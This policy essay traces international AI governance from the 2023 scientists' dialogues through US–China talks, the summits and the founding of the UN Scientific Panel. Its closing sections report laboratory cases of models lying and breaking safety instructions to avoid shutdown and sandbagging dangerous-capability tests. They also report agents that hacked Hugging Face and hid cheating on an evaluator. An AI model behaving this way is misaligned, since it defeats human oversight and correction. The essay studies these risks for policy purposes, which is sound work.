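In October 2023, scientists from the United States, China, Britain, Canada and Europe met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, and called for coordinated global action on AI safety research and governance. They published their statement on the eve of the Bletchley summit, where China and the United States both signed a declaration. The scientists deserve little credit for that declaration, because diplomats had already been negotiating the text for weeks.

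In Beijing in March 2024, Geoffrey Hinton joined the group, and its proposals became much more specific. It proposed red lines against AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power, deceives its creators, helps build weapons of mass destruction or carries out cyberattacks. Signatories included Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister for foreign affairs, and Zhang Peng, chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. The scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials the next day, and the organisers said the officials were enthusiastic.

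Participants in the Venice talks of September 2024 called AI safety a global public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it, whoever pays. They asked for international agreements and institutions to prepare for emergencies, safety guarantees from developers, and independent research on verification. According to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, developers would have to show their own governments that their systems would not cross the Beijing red lines, and countries could make access to their markets depend on meeting global standards. The signatories included Mary Robinson and a serving official from Singapore's digital regulator.

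**Shanghai, July 2025.** Hinton, Yao, Russell and Zhou Bowen, head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, were among those who met to discuss deception by AI. In a statement, they warned that some systems already showed the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control. They asked governments to require safety tests and monitoring, and to agree on red lines that others could verify, with an international body to coordinate the work. They also wanted research into systems that are safe by design. Afterwards they again met senior Chinese officials and company executives.

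Governments have adopted little of what the scientists' meetings called for. Two months after the Beijing meeting, 16 companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them, and Zhang's signature in Beijing may have made its promise easier. In April 2025, Singapore's government brought American and Chinese researchers together to agree on research priorities, which resembled part of the Venice request. China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization a few days after the Shanghai meeting, but the proposal included no red lines.

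No government has adopted the Beijing list. Leaders have instead taken up the general phrase "human control", which they could have come up with on their own. It may be too early to judge, since eight years passed between the American argument in India and the missile-defence treaty, but AI developers are unlikely to wait that long.

### Official talks between the United States and China

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their governments should discuss AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. They issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round while Biden was in office.

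The two delegations had partly different worries. American researchers talked about superintelligence, while Chinese researchers and officials more often stressed threats to social stability and state security, including chatbots that give forbidden answers. Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University says in *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race* (2026) that cooperation is even harder without a shared view of "what problem we're trying to tackle".

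When Biden and Xi met in Peru in November 2024, they affirmed in a single sentence that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This was an easy commitment, because neither planned to hand that decision to a machine, but it gave later negotiators an agreement to build on.

Talks resumed under President Trump. On the eve of a May summit in Beijing, Singer (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that earlier dialogues had failed but this time could be different. At the summit, Trump and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as China's foreign ministry confirmed in The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* (2026). They left out chip controls, the hardest subject. In *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026), MLex attributes this partly to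 China's progress towards making its own chips, which had made relief from them less urgent.

AI came up again in September, during trade consultations that Chinese state media called "candid, in-depth and constructive" (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Later that month Xi visited Washington, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both announcements. They match almost word for word, but the American text has "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese has "AI", even though the White House had announced that the two leaders agreed on the American term, according to CBS News. Analysts told CBS that the visit brought no major breakthrough but that new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

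On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to use the dialogue to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The subject is well chosen because a government can describe how it tests for hacking ability without revealing how well its own models score.

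The incident channel is still mostly a promise. It is meant to let either government promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, but neither has said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is also unclear which incidents count as serious, and whether American officials would have had to alert Beijing in July, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. By contrast, the 1963 agreement that set up the Washington–Moscow hotline specified the cable route and the equipment, and operators on both sides tested the line every hour.

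A working phone line between governments helps only if both sides are willing to answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from the American defence secretary.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said their understanding on military AI would stop AI from taking major military actions autonomously. That is wider than the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons but vaguer, because "major" could mean almost anything. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. The United States tightened its chip controls that week, and they also covered data centres outside China that rent computing power to Chinese customers. AsiaOne reports that Bessent saw no conflict between the two countries' competition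 and the military understanding.

The two leaders should meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The main advantage of putting AI on the same agenda as tariffs and farm purchases is that meetings are frequent, and the main danger is that a quarrel about something else could end the AI talks too. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the new chip controls, an unfinished tariff deal and political change in Washington as threats to the whole relationship.

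### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain held an "AI Safety Summit" at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where 28 countries and the EU recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The hosts of the next summit, in May 2024, left "safety" out of the name, calling it the "AI Seoul Summit", and added innovation and inclusion to the agenda. Ministers there still promised to work out shared thresholds for severe risk before the following summit in Paris.

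France hosted that meeting in February 2025 as the "AI Action Summit", and the thresholds did not appear. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the audience he had come to talk about opportunity instead of safety. India's "AI Impact Summit" followed in New Delhi in February 2026. Catastrophic risk was still discussed, but mainly in side events. The organisers of one such session, covered in Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), warned that companies were deploying AI much faster than anyone was making it safe.

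Several things moved the summits away from catastrophic risk. Each host chose the agenda. France wanted investment, and India wanted benefits for developing countries. The guest list also grew to include governments with more immediate concerns than extinction, and the American government changed between the Seoul and Paris summits.

The governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned its most durable product, the International AI Safety Report, which did not depend on the next summit's host. For the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Organisers who expect political interest to fade would do well to commission work of this kind at the first meeting.

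### The Security Council and the Global Dialogue

The UN Security Council first debated AI in July 2023. South Korea's president chaired its session of 24 September 2025, where Bengio spoke and the American delegate rejected central control of AI. The Council took up the subject again in September 2026. It has never used its binding powers on frontier AI, and the American and Chinese vetoes make it unlikely to do so. For now the sessions mainly put governments' positions on record.

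The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every UN member and has no binding powers. The General Assembly gave it the job of discussing cooperation, sharing good practice and encouraging open discussion, as the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* explains. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the first session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It had a plenary on each of four themes:

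- the opportunities and effects of AI
- the gap between countries that have AI and those that do not
- safe and trustworthy AI
- human rights and human oversight

Companies, academics and campaigners then joined governments for a session comparing the Dialogue with other forums.

More than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states attended, according to EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026). The United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth. The UN Scientific Panel presented its first report. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, proposed a pledge on child safety, a guarantee of access to AI for developing countries, and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030.

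The meeting produced proposals and speeches but no new obligations. That January, NYU CIC's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) had suggested six outcomes for the first two sessions, starting with a global framework for evaluating frontier models, which governments still do not have.

Experts at the July forum disagreed about how much this mattered. Some were optimistic, saying that the panel's report had widened the UN's discussion from capacity-building to include safety, and that developing countries had a real chance to shape the debate. Others thought the discussions had stayed abstract and saw no clear path forward, particularly with a new secretary-general due in January.

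Three lawyers writing for EJIL: Talk! read the national statements and found frequent calls for coordination but very little about where states might prevent AI from becoming a threat to peace. The statements also did not share a basis in human rights, which the EU, Australia and Uruguay stressed but the main group of developing countries did not mention. The lawyers thought universal access to AI was the only theme likely to produce commitments.

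The Dialogue's next session will be in New York in May 2027, when its present mandate ends. The Scientific Panel has a three-year term, so unless the General Assembly renews the Dialogue's mandate, the panel will keep producing reports after the forum set up to discuss them has ended.

### Choosing who talks, and about what

Talks between two states are quicker and include the countries that matter most for training limits. In July 1963, American, Soviet and British negotiators finished the partial test ban in less than two weeks and opened it to all states. More than a hundred had signed by the end of the year. France and China did not sign, and they kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. Talks among all states are slower, but they let countries that bear the risk be heard, and a rule that many governments helped write is harder to dismiss as a private bargain.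 For loss of control, it makes sense to start with Washington and Beijing and bring in other countries early, before the text is fixed.

Secrecy helps in exploratory talks because negotiators can make an offer and withdraw it without humiliation, as Baruch could not in 1946. It is also necessary when an incident reveals an unpatched weakness. But a secret understanding gives companies, courts and later governments nothing to rely on. The public learned of the Shenzhen understanding from a television interview with one side's treasury secretary, and a future dispute over its meaning would be hard to settle. Holding talks in private and then publishing a text avoids most of these problems.

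Limiting the agenda to catastrophic risk keeps talks from drifting to other subjects, as the summits did. But it also gives many governments little reason to attend, and the United States and China do not fully agree on which catastrophes to discuss. A broad agenda attracts more countries and allows trades, such as access to AI in return for incident reports, but delegates can spend two days on easier subjects. The UN is therefore a sensible place for the broad agenda, while talks between the United States and China can stay with a few dangers that both recognise, such as an AI system attacking computers in both countries.

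### Signs that talks have stalled

Governments rarely announce that a dialogue has failed, so outsiders have to look for other evidence:

- **The next meeting has no date.** After Geneva in May 2024, American and Chinese officials had none. The Global Dialogue will be in the same position after New York unless it gets a new mandate.
- **Leaders repeat the same principle without adding detail.** Both powers have endorsed human control since 2024. By now they could have agreed on what a human must approve and how long that person should have to decide.
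- **Nobody tests the channel.** If the incident line still has no named staff and no practice alerts by the middle of 2027, it is probably just an announcement.
- **Technical experts stop coming.** Diplomats can keep a conversation going for years, but they cannot compare methods for testing a model's hacking skills.
- **One side suspends talks over something unrelated.** In July 2024 China halted nuclear arms-control talks with the United States because of American weapons sales to Taiwan.

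## Founding a scientific panel and choosing its members

A standing panel is harder to abandon than a series of talks, because it has members, a deadline and a report to deliver. Talks can lapse when nobody sets the next date. The UN Scientific Panel went from recommendation to first meeting in less than 18 months, which is quick for the UN. Governments managed this partly by letting the panel's members write most of its working rules.

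### The French and Canadian plan of 2018

In December 2018 Canada and France announced an International Panel on AI, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The United States was the only G7 country to hold out. American officials objected that the panel would duplicate the OECD's work and might burden AI companies.

The plan had changed by the time the United States joined the Global Partnership on AI in May 2020. Michael Kratsios, then the US chief technology officer, presented membership as a way to counter China. The partnership began work the next month with 15 founding members, a secretariat at the OECD in Paris, and working groups on responsible AI, data, the future of work and commercial innovation. Its experts ran useful practical projects but produced no regular assessment of AI's dangers. China never joined. In 2024 the partnership merged with the OECD's AI programme.

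The United States had joined, but the founders had lost the assessments that were the purpose of the original plan. The UN later kept the assessments but lost American support.

### From an advisory body to a resolution

In October 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, set up a High-Level Advisory Body on AI, with members from governments, companies and universities. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), recommended an independent scientific panel that would report every year and issue extra reports when new risks appeared. The advisers also considered an international AI agency but did not yet recommend one.

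One worry behind the UN panel was that few countries had a say in how AI is governed. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) cites a UN count of 118 countries that had taken part in none of the influential international efforts to govern AI. A panel inside the UN would at least give all of them the same evidence at the same time.

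Days after the advisers reported, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on digital cooperation, and committed themselves to creating the panel. Spain and Costa Rica then led negotiations on the details. The result was resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which is only four pages long. Its main terms are:

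- Forty experts serve for three years in their personal capacity. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff are ineligible.
- They review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts and publish one report a year, with shorter briefs if they want. The reports can inform policy but not prescribe it.
- The members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.
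- The co-chairs answer questions from the General Assembly up to twice a year and present the annual report at the Global Dialogue.

The Assembly adopted the resolution on the AI panel without a vote on 26 August 2025. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the American delegate demanded a vote that morning on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states. The United States could also have demanded a vote on the AI panel, but did not do so until the Assembly appointed the panel's members.

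### Experts or states as members

The UN had founded a scientific body on a frightening technology before. In December 1955, amid public fear of fallout from hydrogen bomb tests, the General Assembly created the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation. Its members were 15 states, including the United States and the Soviet Union, each represented by a scientist. Some governments supported the committee partly because it helped deflect calls for an immediate end to testing.

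State membership suited the committee's job of collecting and comparing fallout measurements, because governments held them. In its first report, in 1958, the committee warned that even the smallest amounts of radiation were liable to cause genetic harm. This finding was uncomfortable for the three countries then testing bombs, all of which had scientists on the committee. The Soviet representative wanted the report to call for an immediate end to tests, which was Soviet policy, but the majority refused. The scientists could agree on the biology more easily than on what to do about it. The committee now has 31 member states and has since assessed the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima.

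Having states as members would do less to get an AI panel good data, because companies hold most of it. A government could order its companies to supply the data, but it could do the same for a panel of independent experts. The main benefit of state membership would be commitment, since a government finds it harder to dismiss a report that its own representative helped write.

Personal membership lets experts serve on the panel even if their government opposes it. The United States opposed the panel, but two American computer scientists, Vipin Kumar and Martha Palmer, sit on it. If states had been the members, the US government could have left its seat empty.

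### A plenary of governments or none

Governments can also influence a panel without sitting on it. The climate panel and its counterpart for biodiversity each have a plenary, a meeting of all member governments that sets the rules and approves summaries. Negotiators had to decide whether the AI panel should have anything similar.

Oweke, who negotiated for the bloc of 134 developing countries, describes the dispute in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The bloc wanted a limited channel for governments to guide the panel's administration and governance, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

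Both sides had a reasonable case. Countries that depend on foreign AI wanted assurance that the panel would study their problems, not just California's. But a channel open to Uganda would also be open to the governments that host the frontier laboratories, which have the most to lose from an alarming report. For catastrophic risk, I think the richer countries were right. The drawback is that no government has to endorse the panel's findings, so any government can ignore them.

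In May 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* had suggested a compromise. An advisory council would approve each report, by a two-thirds majority if it could not reach consensus, and could amend the wording by the same majority. This would prevent any single country from blocking a finding, but a large bloc might rewrite one. If the council had mirrored the UN's membership, the 134 developing countries would have had 69% of the votes, just enough to amend a report by themselves.

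The negotiators chose neither a plenary nor a council. Oweke writes that they could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague resolution out of political expediency. The resolution contains no procedure for weighing evidence, settling disagreements or deciding when a member should step aside. The co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must write and apply these rules themselves, whereas governments write the rules for the climate panel.

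Each side still claimed success. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the developing countries, said their "considerable flexibility" should not be mistaken for giving up their priorities. Denmark's delegate, speaking for the EU, stressed the panel's scientific independence.

### The secretariat, the money and the clock

A secretariat can shape a panel by choosing which papers reach the members and who writes the first draft. Oweke says governments were wary of giving the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, because UN agencies compete for mandates and donors. They preferred to draw on a working group of many agencies. But the resolution asked only for "appropriate" support. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, the digital office coordinates the secretariat, with staff from UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency. The UN also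 says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that nobody at the UN reviews or approves the findings.

A single government could have hosted the secretariat instead, as Britain does for the International AI Safety Report. That would have been simpler and probably faster, but it would have made the panel seem to belong to the host country. The UN office has an interest in the UN doing more about AI, though a weaker one than a country has in protecting its AI companies.

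The resolution provides no new money. The secretary-general has to support the panel from existing resources, and states, companies and foundations can make voluntary contributions as long as the UN publishes them. The first report lists Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropy started with the eBay founder's fortune, as donors. Regular UN funding would have been steadier, but it would have meant a fight over the UN budget, to which the United States is the largest contributor.

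A three-year term gives members time to learn the work and lets the panel bring in new expertise as AI changes. But all 40 terms end on the same day, 11 February 2029. Staggered terms, with perhaps a third of the members leaving each year, would have kept experienced people on the panel.

Governments also gave themselves an earlier chance to change or end the panel, when they review the Global Digital Compact. That review is expected in September 2027, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). By then the members will have published a preliminary report and a full one. They will have written both knowing that governments would soon decide the panel's future, which gives them a reason to avoid offending anyone powerful. A guaranteed second term for the panel would have removed that reason.

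### Military AI

The panel cannot study military AI. This limit tightened over successive drafts in the summer of 2025. One June draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) mentioned the non-military domain only when describing the Compact. In the 24 June draft, the whole resolution "focuses on" non-military AI. The 17 July draft limited the activities of both the panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI, and the final resolution kept that wording.

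Leaving military AI out probably made consensus possible, since several large military powers would have resisted a UN inquiry into their weapons. But it also means the panel cannot assess one of the few AI dangers that both the US and China have recognised, in the Trump–Xi understanding of November 2026 on human control of military AI. The radiation committee of 1955, by contrast, spent its early years studying the fallout from its members' own bombs.

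The limit matters less for general-purpose models, because a bank and an army can use the same model. The panel can assess whether such a model could hack a power grid, but not whether a military system gives an officer enough time to overrule it.

### Choosing forty people

The UN received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries between 25 September and 31 October 2025. The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* asked for outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, and promised a balance of regions and sexes. Governments could also nominate people, and the secretary-general, António Guterres, had to give those nominations "due consideration". *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* says that the UN's digital office, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union reviewed the candidates independently. Guterres then sent a single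 list of 40 names to the General Assembly.

The list had 19 women and 21 men of 37 nationalities. China, Germany and the United States each had two members, the maximum allowed. This range makes it hard to call the panel a club of rich countries, but the limit applies to nationality, not place of work. According to the biographies in the United Nations' *Panel Members*, eight members hold posts at universities in the United States, including the Senegalese, Iranian and Latvian members. This weakens the main objection to regional quotas, that they exclude people who know the most advanced research. It also means that fewer members live with the problems of poorer countries than their nationalities suggest.

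On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. AP (2026) called the result overwhelming, which was true among those who voted, but 72 of the 193 member states did not vote.

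The American delegate, who had requested the vote, called the panel and the Dialogue "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She also said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained about the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, the Inquirer reported.

The first complaint is weak, because a panel that reviews published research takes no authority from anyone. The complaint about selection is stronger, because public criteria as broad as "outstanding expertise" cannot explain why these 40 people were chosen over more than 2,500 others. A short published reason for each choice would have helped.

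Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, Andrei Neznamov, a managing director at the state-owned bank Sberbank. The Assembly voted on the whole list, so Ukraine could not oppose him alone and abstained. Yutaka Matsuo, another member, also has official ties, as chair of an expert committee on AI strategy for Japan's cabinet. Such members serve in a personal capacity, which frees them from instructions, but they may still avoid positions that could put their jobs at risk.

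The members held their first meeting on 3 March 2026 and elected Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa of the Philippines as co-chairs. Ressa, a journalist, won the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize for defending freedom of expression. The members first met in person in Madrid in April, less than three months before their report was due.

By then the members were creating procedures that the resolution had not provided. In the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), held that June, Bengio described how members chose seven themes and ranked the working groups they wanted to join. Any member could read another group's drafts and attend its meetings. After Madrid, volunteers from every group formed a small editorial team that met weekly and handled urgent decisions. These arrangements help prevent one faction from quietly writing a chapter, but they are informal,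 and the members could change them at any time.

Governments were still testing the limits of the panel's mandate. At the same session, Uruguay asked on behalf of the developing countries whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", although the resolution those countries had accepted does not let the panel prescribe policy.

### Independence from companies

Negotiators who fought over government influence mostly agreed that the panel should be independent of large technology companies. Yet four of the 40 members have their main jobs at such companies in the United States:

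| Member | Nationality | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Ethiopia | Microsoft |
| Joëlle Barral | France | Google DeepMind |
| Maximilian Nickel | Germany | Meta |
| Silvio Savarese | Italy | Salesforce |

None of the 40 works for OpenAI or Anthropic, but Microsoft has invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, and Google has invested billions in Anthropic. Other members have business interests too. Román Orús, for example, co-founded the Spanish AI company Multiverse Computing.

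There is a good argument for having some company researchers, since much of the best work on frontier models happens inside companies and a panel of outsiders might misread it. But these researchers may be unable to share what they know, because their employers can hold them to confidentiality. The process would also give them a chance to soften a warning if they wanted to. The four of them cannot outvote the other 36 members, but the panel works by consensus, which gives a determined minority more influence than its numbers suggest. Ressa told the Assembly that reaching agreement among 40 people meant building "toward the center", and that the report was therefore "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling".

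The resolution relies mainly on disclosure to guard against conflicts of interest. Candidates must declare financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep their declarations up to date. But the resolution does not require the UN to publish the declarations and has no rule for excluding a member from a discussion. In June the EU's delegate asked how the panel managed conflicts in practice, and how it kept members' employers from seeing its internal deliberations.

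A week after the report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the report had not established the panel's independence. They are researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, and Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended the panel. They stressed that they had no evidence of capture and did not doubt the members' integrity, but objected that readers had no way to check the panel's independence.

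Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the report names its donors but gives no amounts or conditions, and includes no declarations of members' interests. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, while the climate panel keeps individual forms confidential and has a standing committee review them. Tucker and colleagues want the AI panel to publish full declarations and set up a committee that can require members to step aside. They would also pool donors' money so that no government's gift pays for a particular piece of work, and separate the scientific work from the UN's digital office.

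They also questioned whether governments could filter the reports. The panel has a fairly good answer. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) stated in its preliminary report that it had full discretion over the content, and the resolution gives governments no power to approve the text. Governments influence the panel through appointments, money and the 2027 review.

Critics also said that the report emphasised frontier AI and catastrophic risk over the everyday harms of existing systems, and that this matched the research interests of some prominent members. A defender could say that governments asked for an assessment of risks, and that a danger can deserve attention because it is severe and poorly understood. Only one of the panel's seven working groups has security in its title, and that group also covers the environment. Still, it would help to explain how the members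 ranked their topics, because Bengio co-chairs the panel and also chairs the International AI Safety Report, and a sceptical government can otherwise attribute the emphasis to him.

The members had less than five months between their appointment and the report, which explains some of the omissions but not the missing declarations. Candidates had already submitted these with their nominations, and publishing them would have required little work beyond removing private details.

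The pressure grew in September, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A few wealthy donors pay for much of the world's research on catastrophic AI risk, and some of them also backed these companies early on. A panel that excluded everyone with such a tie would lose many of the people who know the subject best. But governments should not have to learn about these ties from a newspaper investigation. The members can publish their declarations of interest at any time, and the General Assembly can make publication compulsory at the 2027 review.

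## Writing an assessment that governments will accept

The UN Scientific Panel has members and a deadline, but governments are free to ignore what it writes. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, founded in 1988 by the UN's weather and environment agencies, has always faced the same problem, so it has governments approve the summary of each report sentence by sentence. This is slow, but it commits governments to the result. Neither of the two main international reports on AI is approved this way.

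### The climate panel's procedure

The climate panel's 2021 report on the physical science of climate change took a little over four years:

1. **Scoping.** Experts met in May 2017 to draft an outline, and governments approved it that September. Governments therefore chose the questions but not the answers.
2. **Author selection.** Governments and observer organisations nominated experts, and the panel's elected scientific leadership, its bureau, chose 234 authors from among them.
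3. **First draft.** In 2019, 750 outside experts sent 23,462 comments.
4. **Second draft.** In 2020, experts and governments sent another 51,387. The authors have to answer every comment, and the panel publishes the comments and answers.
5. **Final draft.** Governments sent 3,158 more comments in 2021, for a total of 78,007.
6. **Line-by-line approval.** Delegates met online for two weeks and went through the summary for policymakers. Every sentence needed consensus, and the authors could refuse a change that contradicted their chapters. Governments then accepted the full report as a whole, without rewriting it.

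An assessment's authors settle disagreements by discussion. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, describes this as reasoned agreement instead of voting. If the authors still disagree, they can set out the alternative interpretations and use standard terms to express their uncertainty.

Those terms form two scales. **Confidence** runs from very low to very high and depends on how much good evidence there is and how far experts agree. **Likelihood** expresses a probability in words, so "likely" means at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. A finding can therefore have high confidence and a low likelihood if scientists understand an event well and know it is rare.

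The scales let readers follow how a judgement changes over time. In 1995 the climate panel saw a "discernible" human influence on the climate. In 2001 it judged that human activity was likely to have caused most of the recent warming. It raised this to very likely in 2007 and to extremely likely, meaning a probability of at least 95%, in 2013. In 2021, 31 years after its first report, it called human influence on warming "unequivocal".

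### What governments cut in Berlin

Governments met in Berlin in April 2014 to approve a summary on how to reduce emissions. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had co-led the chapter on international cooperation, complained in an open letter that delegates had removed about three-quarters of the summary's text on that subject. He said they would approve the section only if it left out anything that made any individual government uncomfortable. Delegates also deleted graphs that showed emissions for countries grouped by income.

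Many of these delegates were also negotiating the treaty that became the Paris Agreement. A graph showing fast-growing emissions in middle-income countries could have supported the argument that those countries should cut more. The deleted material stayed in the full report, but few ministers read full reports.

Governments would probably behave the same way over AI. Unlike a statement that temperatures are rising, which blames no one in particular, a statement that frontier models are unsafe would implicate a handful of companies in two countries. Line-by-line approval of an AI summary would therefore be more like the Berlin session than the relatively smooth sessions on physics.

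### Two procedures for AI

More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, and Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over its content. Advisers nominated by 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU could comment on drafts but could not block any of the text. AI companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also commented, as did groups such as the Royal Society and the Mozilla Foundation.

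The writers may cite work that has not been peer reviewed. They have little choice, because much of the evidence on frontier models appears first in company reports and preprints. Bommasani explains that they judge a source by its originality, its impact and how openly it presents its methods and limitations. This means they have to rely on their own judgement more than the climate panel's writers do.

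The 40 members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published their preliminary report on 1 July 2026, about four months after their first meeting. They had full discretion and made no recommendations. The panel says the text represents a "broad consensus" and that readers should not expect any member to endorse every point.

| | Climate panel, 2021 | International AI Safety Report, 2026 | UN Scientific Panel, July 2026 |
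|---|---|---|---|
| Writers | 234 authors | Over 100 experts | 40 members |
| Time taken | Over four years | About a year between editions | About four months |
| Final say on the summary | Governments, with authors able to refuse errors | Writers | Members |
| Uncertainty | Fixed scales | Ordinary language | Ordinary language |

### What the AI reports found

The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, said that experts' views on the risk of losing control of AI differed "greatly". e-mc2.gr's *What International AI Safety report says on jobs, climate, cyberwar and more* quotes three positions from it: that loss of control is implausible, that it is likely, and that it is a modest risk that deserves attention because it would be so severe. The 2026 edition judged that current systems lacked the abilities to cause loss of control but were improving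 in relevant ones, such as working without supervision. Experts still disagreed about how likely it was.

Five months later the UN Scientific Panel wrote that the risk "grows significantly" as people give AI systems more freedom to act, and that current oversight cannot adequately manage it. The two judgements conflict less than they seem to, because the February one was about what existing systems could do and the July one was mainly about how the risk is changing.

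The panel's evidence on capability is fairly strong. The length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems could complete had been doubling every four to seven months. On a test of AI research engineering, AI agents outperformed human researchers on tasks of up to two hours, although they succeeded less often on eight-hour tasks. The panel noted that AI had improved since those results came out, so they are best treated as a minimum. It also cited reports that developers use AI to write 75% of their new code, which some forecasters expect to speed up progress further. This evidence shows that a model would be better equipped if it tried to escape control, but it doesn't show that a model would try.

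**Deception.** The evidence on what models try to do comes mostly from laboratories. In some experiments, models have lied, cheated and broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Models can also sometimes recognise when they are being tested. The panel warned that a model able to deceive and to recognise tests might deliberately do badly on a test for dangerous abilities, either because someone told it to or of its own accord. The 2026 International AI Safety Report similarly found that models increasingly tell tests apart from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release.

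These experiments prove that deception can happen, but they don't measure how often it happens in ordinary use. Researchers often design the situation to tempt the model, so although the tests are worth running, their results are a poor estimate of that frequency.

The UN Scientific Panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence that they sometimes do not. Reading a model's written reasoning may reveal dangerous plans, but only if the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. Another method trains a detector on a model's internal activity to judge whether it is being honest. Outsiders cannot run this detector on a closed model unless the developer gives them deeper access. Developers also design most of the safety tests for their own models and choose most of the results that government experts see.

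The International AI Safety Report likewise found that no single safeguard is reliable, and discussed layering them so that one may catch what another misses. Layers help most when they fail for different reasons, but a model that realises it is being tested could get past several kinds of test at once.

The UN Scientific Panel set out economic forecasts ranging from almost no extra growth to a tenfold rise in output, and explained which assumptions accounted for the differences. In its main passages on loss of control, it does not similarly explain who disagrees and why, although its mandate includes recording disagreement.

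### The September dispute over "apocalyptic" language

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI recorded more of the disagreement in its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which covers the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. According to the brief, the agents also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. The incident was much better evidence than a laboratory scenario because no human directed the individual steps.

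The members still gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. They wrote that some experts consider human extinction or marginalisation plausible while others think it highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate exists. Wright (2026), in *Traditional Safety Measures are ‘Unraveling’ as AI Advances, UN Panel Warns*, quotes their conclusion that, given the severity, risk management needs "far greater attention and resources", which comes close to a recommendation. Wright also writes that the panel "called for" whistleblower protection and emergency shutdown measures, but the UN presents these as options for governments to consider.

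The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), is blunter than this careful wording and states that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". It adds that the members do not predict a severe loss of control, but also do not take the uncertainty as a sign that AI will stay controllable.

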